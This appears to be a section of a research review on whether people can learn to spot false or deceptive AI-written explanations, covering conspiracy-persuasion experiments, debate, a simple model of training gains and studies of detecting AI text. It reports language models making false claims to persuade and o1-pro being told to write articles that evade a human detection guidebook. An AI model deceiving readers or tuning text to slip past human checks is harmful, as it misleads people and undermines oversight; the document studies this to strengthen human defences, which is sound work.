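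Another AI system that could search the web checked the models' factual claims. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of relevant, checkable claims that this system rated as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for: belief | Arguing for: false claims | Arguing against: belief | Arguing against: false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
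| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

With the standard version, false claims were about five times as common in arguments for a conspiracy as in arguments against one, so they would have been an excellent cue for any reader who could recognise them. But in each of the first two studies, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. In the first, those arguments averaged 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. Participants also said the arguments for the conspiracy gave them more new information, which helps explain why they didn't reject the false claims.

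Telling the model to be accurate removed about two thirds of its power to promote conspiracies and had little effect on its power to debunk them. Much of its success in promoting conspiracies therefore seems to have depended on false premises. The remaining 4.6 points may have come from false claims the model still made, or from true facts it selected and arranged to mislead.

In a fourth study, Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a newer model, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy, but this protects readers only if the deceiver uses a model that refuses.

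#### Quantity and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with expert humans, including world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, the AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it only when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information, faster.

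Extra information affects the cues even when it is true. A longer argument gives readers more chances to find an error, but less time to check each statement. In the conspiracy studies, the models made about 12 or 13 relevant, checkable claims per conversation. Even the standard GPT-4o made about three accurate or debatable claims for every false one when it argued for a conspiracy, so a reader who checked only one claim would usually have found nothing clearly wrong.

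### Are falsehoods harder to defend under questioning?

Some of these results suggest that the truth keeps an advantage. In the first conspiracy study, arguments against the theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. False beliefs were also easy to reverse, although participants had not caught the deception themselves. The researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

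The quiz takers became less willing on their own to follow Claude's false arguments, by about 1.6 points with each question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. Their willingness to follow its true arguments did not change significantly, whereas blanket scepticism would have reduced both. Liu and colleagues also found that people who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5%, down from 72.6%). These analyses were unplanned, but they suggest that readers can become more cautious on other questions after Claude contradicts something they know well. No such decline appeared with human persuaders.

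Questioning the model offers limited protection. Participants in the conspiracy studies could challenge the AI, but their belief in the conspiracy still increased. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, conversation alone didn't protect people from the consistently wrong model. A reader who doesn't know which premise is false doesn't know what to ask about, and a capable model can answer a general challenge with more invented evidence.

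An opponent who knows the subject can ask better questions. Kirchner and colleagues summarise several experiments on debate, in which two sides argue for different answers in front of a judge. Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues found that debaters trained only to be persuasive could still help judges who were not experts. Training that makes a lone explanation misleading may therefore help readers when another model is equally rewarded for exposing its errors. In most of these experiments, the debaters argued about a story and could support their case with verified quotations, which judges could rely on. In an earlier experiment with human debaters, Parrish and colleagues found that debate did not make judges with limited time more accurate.

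## Would readers trained on weak explanations do better against strong ones?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. To do so, researchers would train people on one model's false explanations, then give them explanations from a stronger model or from one trained to persuade. The benefit of the training would depend on whether readers could still find the flaws they had learned to look for, and whether those flaws were still more common in false explanations than in true ones.

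### A simple model of the gain from training

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a course teaches readers to look for one kind of flaw, such as a contradiction. The flaw appears in a share qF of false explanations and a share qT of true ones. Readers notice it with probability d (unrelated to d′) when it is there, and think they see it with probability f when it isn't. They reject an explanation if they think they see the flaw and accept it otherwise.

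Readers can reject a false explanation because they notice a real flaw, which happens with probability qF × d, or because they imagine one, which happens with probability (1 − qF) × f. Together these give

rejection of false explanations = f + qF(d − f)

The formula for true explanations has qT in place of qF. Subtracting the second rejection rate from the first gives

discrimination = (qF − qT)(d − f)

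The first bracket depends on the authors of the explanations and the second on the readers, so a course can change only the second.

Suppose the course raises d from 0.4 to 0.8, but also raises f from 0.10 to 0.15 because people who look harder for flaws imagine more of them. If 5% of true explanations contain the flaw, readers reject 11.5% of true explanations before the course and 18.25% after it. The table shows the other results.

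| False explanations with the flaw | False explanations rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% → 47.5% | 0.135 → 0.2925 |
| 5% | 11.5% → 18.25% | 0 → 0 |
| 2% | 10.6% → 16.3% | −0.009 → −0.0195 |

Against a careless author, whose false explanations contain the flaw half the time, the course more than doubles readers' discrimination between true and false explanations. Measured by d′ instead, discrimination rises from 0.53 to 0.84. Against an author whose false explanations have the flaw no more often than true ones, the skill readers learned doesn't help them tell the two apart, and they reject more explanations of both kinds.

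If qF falls below qT, readers reject true explanations more often than false ones, and the course makes this worse. That could happen if deceivers checked their drafts for contradictions and honest authors didn't.

Even against the careless author, the course leads readers to reject 6.75 more of every 100 true explanations, along with 22.5 more of every 100 false ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the explanations they read are false.

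If a more capable model made the flaw a tenth as common in both true and false explanations, discrimination would also fall to a tenth. If the flaw appeared in 4% of false explanations and 1% of true ones, the course would still double discrimination, but only from about 1 percentage point to 2.

#### Where the assumptions may fail

The model uses the same d for every author, but a stronger author's flaws may be harder to see, like the single wrong division in Kirchner and colleagues' painting problem. If trained readers notice only 30% of such flaws, d − f is 0.15, half the value for untrained readers with obvious flaws. Longer explanations may also raise f. A reader with a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step will object to at least one step in 18% of ten-step explanations and 45% of thirty-step ones.

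The model also assumes that readers imagine flaws equally often in true and false explanations. If people look harder for flaws when they doubt a conclusion, f will be higher for claims that sound wrong. This helps readers when the false claims sound wrong, but hurts them when an author picks plausible falsehoods.

Authors may also adapt as readers improve. Training on human ratings tends to remove the flaws that raters notice, so qF may fall as d rises. But a course could teach habits that the model leaves out, such as looking up the one figure on which an argument depends, which would work even against a valid argument from a false premise.

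### Do reasoning skills carry over to new subjects?

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people can learn a rule of reasoning in one setting and use it in another. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike found little transfer even between similar tasks, such as estimating the areas of rectangles of different sizes and shapes. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes how his work helped turn the field against teaching abstract rules. *Teaching reasoning* (Nisbett, Fong and colleagues, 1987) argues instead that even brief training in such rules may improve everyday reasoning.

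Much of the case for optimism comes from *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, in which Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is more likely to resemble its population. A reader needs this rule to recognise a hasty generalisation, one of the fallacies that people most readily excused in Nahar and colleagues' study.

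The first experiment had 347 adults and school pupils. Some read four pages about the rule and watched a demonstration with coloured gumballs, some studied three worked examples, and some did both. They then answered everyday problems in writing. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day and concludes that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. Participants answered well if they noted that the old man had seen far more plays.

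People used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers without training and in 64% after both kinds of training. The share of these statistical answers that used the rule properly also rose, from 54% to 71%. Another group got only a one-sentence statement of the rule and a short example, and did no better than people with no training, so the gain didn't come from a reminder alone.

The skill also carried over to other kinds of problem. All three worked examples dealt with things people can measure, such as sports results, but people who studied them improved just as much on problems about lotteries or personal impressions. In a second experiment, with 166 students, Fong and colleagues varied the type of example and again found that students improved as much on other types of problem as on the type they had studied.

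They also checked whether training made people complain about small samples even when the complaint was wrong, which corresponds to f in the model. In the first experiment, people could make this mistake on seven problems. Training made little difference on four of them. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made the mistake, compared with about 10% of untrained people. On one of those three, people who had seen a worked example with a large enough sample made it less often than people who had learned only the rule. This supports including examples of good arguments in a course on AI explanations.

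#### Remembering to use the rule

Fong and colleagues warn against assuming that training always transfers this well. Their categories of problem were very broad, and the test came straight after the training. Trained participants also read in the test booklet that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, a hint that people reading a chatbot's answer don't get.

Their third experiment suggests how much a hint can matter. They asked why a diner's second meal at an excellent restaurant is usually disappointing. Only 5% of students who had never taken a college statistics course suggested that the first meal might have been unusually good by chance. In a version where the diner chose dishes by dropping a pencil on a menu he couldn't read, 50% did. Among research staff with extensive statistical training, 80% gave a statistical answer even without this hint, though they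 probably differ from students in other ways.

The American Federation of Teachers article *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* describes a similar problem. People read a story about rebels attacking a fortress, then tried to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays. The story contained the solution, but they didn't think to use it. Telling them that the story might help raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

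#### Which rules people can learn

Danry and colleagues recommended teaching logic, but formal logic may be one of the harder skills to transfer. Lehman and colleagues describe a puzzle in which people see four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on the front has an even number on the back. The right choice is A and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but few people pick both. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, neither an intensive lesson on "if-then" rules nor a logic course improved performance. A short lesson on obligations did help, perhaps because people already know how to check rules such as "receipts over $20 need a signature".

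Lehman and colleagues found that graduate training in psychology, medicine and law improved reasoning about if-then problems, but training in chemistry did not. They think psychology and medicine teach students to ask what kind of cause a hypothesis implies, and that law gives them practice reasoning about permissions and duties. A course for chatbot users might therefore work better if it taught them to ask a practical question, such as "Could all of this be true and the answer still be wrong?", rather than formal logic.

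Reviews of critical-thinking courses find modest benefits. TUM Clearing House (2023), a university service that summarises education research, reports an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations from a meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues. This means the average student who took a course would outperform about 62% of those who didn't. Courses that combined applied problems, dialogue and mentoring had a larger effect, of 0.57. *Easier Said Than Taught*, a review of college teaching, finds that teaching critical thinking within a subject helps students apply it in similar contexts (near transfer), but that transfer to new contexts (far transfer) is "elusive".

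Readers do the same task whether a weak or a strong model wrote the explanation, so applying their training to the strong model seems like near transfer. The transfer may be further if they learned to recognise blatant contradictions and now have to compare figures several paragraphs apart. In Fong and colleagues' problems, nobody was trying to hide the small sample, and the researchers scored how people reasoned, not whether they could tell true claims from false ones.

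### Recognising text from an unfamiliar model

Some studies of how people recognise AI-written text come closer to this question in one way, because they test the same readers on several models. But the readers judge who wrote a text, not whether it is true. Recognising AI writing doesn't help them decide which explanations to reject if an AI wrote them all.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that untrained readers performed at chance on news from six models, and that after about 30 items their accuracy fell and they answered "fake" more often. Its figures are inconsistent, however. It counts 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people but says that each person judged at least five items, which would make at least 5,270. The apparent fatigue after 30 items is therefore only a rough guide for planning other experiments.

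In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), training people with examples raised recall, the share of GPT-3's texts they caught, but did not significantly improve accuracy across all types of text. The same pattern would appear if people had just called more texts machine-written.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by showing texts in pairs, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, so that general suspicion couldn't help. Their 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs, and those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate. Their confidence also became a better guide to their accuracy, whereas people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest. But all the AI texts came from GPT-4o, so the improvement might not extend to other models.

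#### Five experienced readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, did change the model. They gave a series of tests to five people who often used language models for writing. Each test had 30 articles by humans and 30 by AI. The readers got no training or feedback, so their skill came from experience. The table shows the share of AI articles each reader caught and, in brackets, the share of human articles they wrongly called AI.

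| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
| 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |

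OpenAI released the o1 model family, which includes o1-pro, during the tests, so it was new to all five readers. For the disguised articles, Russell and colleagues paid the readers to list the clues they used, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed the guidebook.

Four of the five readers still caught at least 87% of the disguised articles, but reader 3 caught none. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Reader 2 did worst with Claude because they relied heavily on words that AI overuses but didn't know which ones Claude overused. Across all five tests, the majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, partly because the readers looked for different things.

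These results are encouraging for training that covers several cues, but they also show that someone can do very well on familiar models and then fail completely on a new one, with no warning. Because the results come from five experienced people, they don't show what a short course would achieve. Style gives a reader many small clues throughout an article, whereas a deceptive explanation may contain a single false premise. The researchers did not study factual accuracy, which didn't seem to be an important clue for these readers.

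In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) studied whether people could judge if a story was true, rather than who wrote it. People told to rely on the story's level of detail, a valid cue, did no better than chance once a language model had rewritten the invented stories to convince human judges.

### How to test transfer directly

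A direct test would need to vary the training and the author separately. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and give them all the same amount of time:

1. The first group practises on a weak model's explanations, half of them false, and after each one learns the right verdict and sees any faulty step.
2. The second group takes the same course with a strong model's explanations.
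3. The third group reads the weak model's explanations with a general warning about AI errors but no feedback, to measure the effect of practice and suspicion alone.

All three groups then judge new explanations from the weak model, a stronger model, the stronger model with instructions to persuade, and a model trained to get false explanations past human readers. Each of these should argue for both the right and the wrong verdict on every claim, with each reader seeing only one version. That would prevent readers from inferring the right verdict from how believable a claim is or from differences in style between honest and deceptive authors. Half of the claims should be true, so that readers can't succeed by rejecting every claim.

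Readers would accept or reject each explanation without being reminded of the course. The researchers would ask them to mark the faulty step only at the end, on a separate set of explanations, because that request is itself a hint. The readers' marks would give estimates of d and f. Independent judges who don't know the right verdicts would look for the same flaws in all the explanations, which would give qF and qT for each author. If readers' actual discrimination differed much from (qF − qT)(d − f), they would have to be using something else, such as their own knowledge.

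Testing readers again about a month later, with new claims, would show whether the skill lasts. In one experiment, Fong and colleagues disguised the test as an opinion survey. Researchers could do the same here, perhaps by presenting the explanations as part of a survey on how helpful chatbots are. Keeping each session to about 24 explanations should limit tiredness.

The main difficulty is that such an experiment could need a lot of people. Suppose each reader judges 12 true and 12 false explanations by one author. With the invented numbers above, about 20 readers per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the benefit of training against the careless author. If only 4% of false explanations and 1% of true ones contained the flaw, the same test would need about 2,800 readers per group. Both figures ignore differences between readers and between claims, so the real numbers would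 be higher. If a small study found no benefit against a strong author, the skill might not have transferred, or it might have transferred but the flaw was too rare for the study to detect the benefit.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by adding a set of strong explanations, half of which contain a flaw. If the first group finds those flaws more often than the third group, the skill has transferred, and any remaining weakness comes from how rarely the flaws occur. If the second group finds them but the first doesn't, the course needs harder examples. If neither group does better than the third, this kind of practice hasn't taught people to find flaws in strong explanations.
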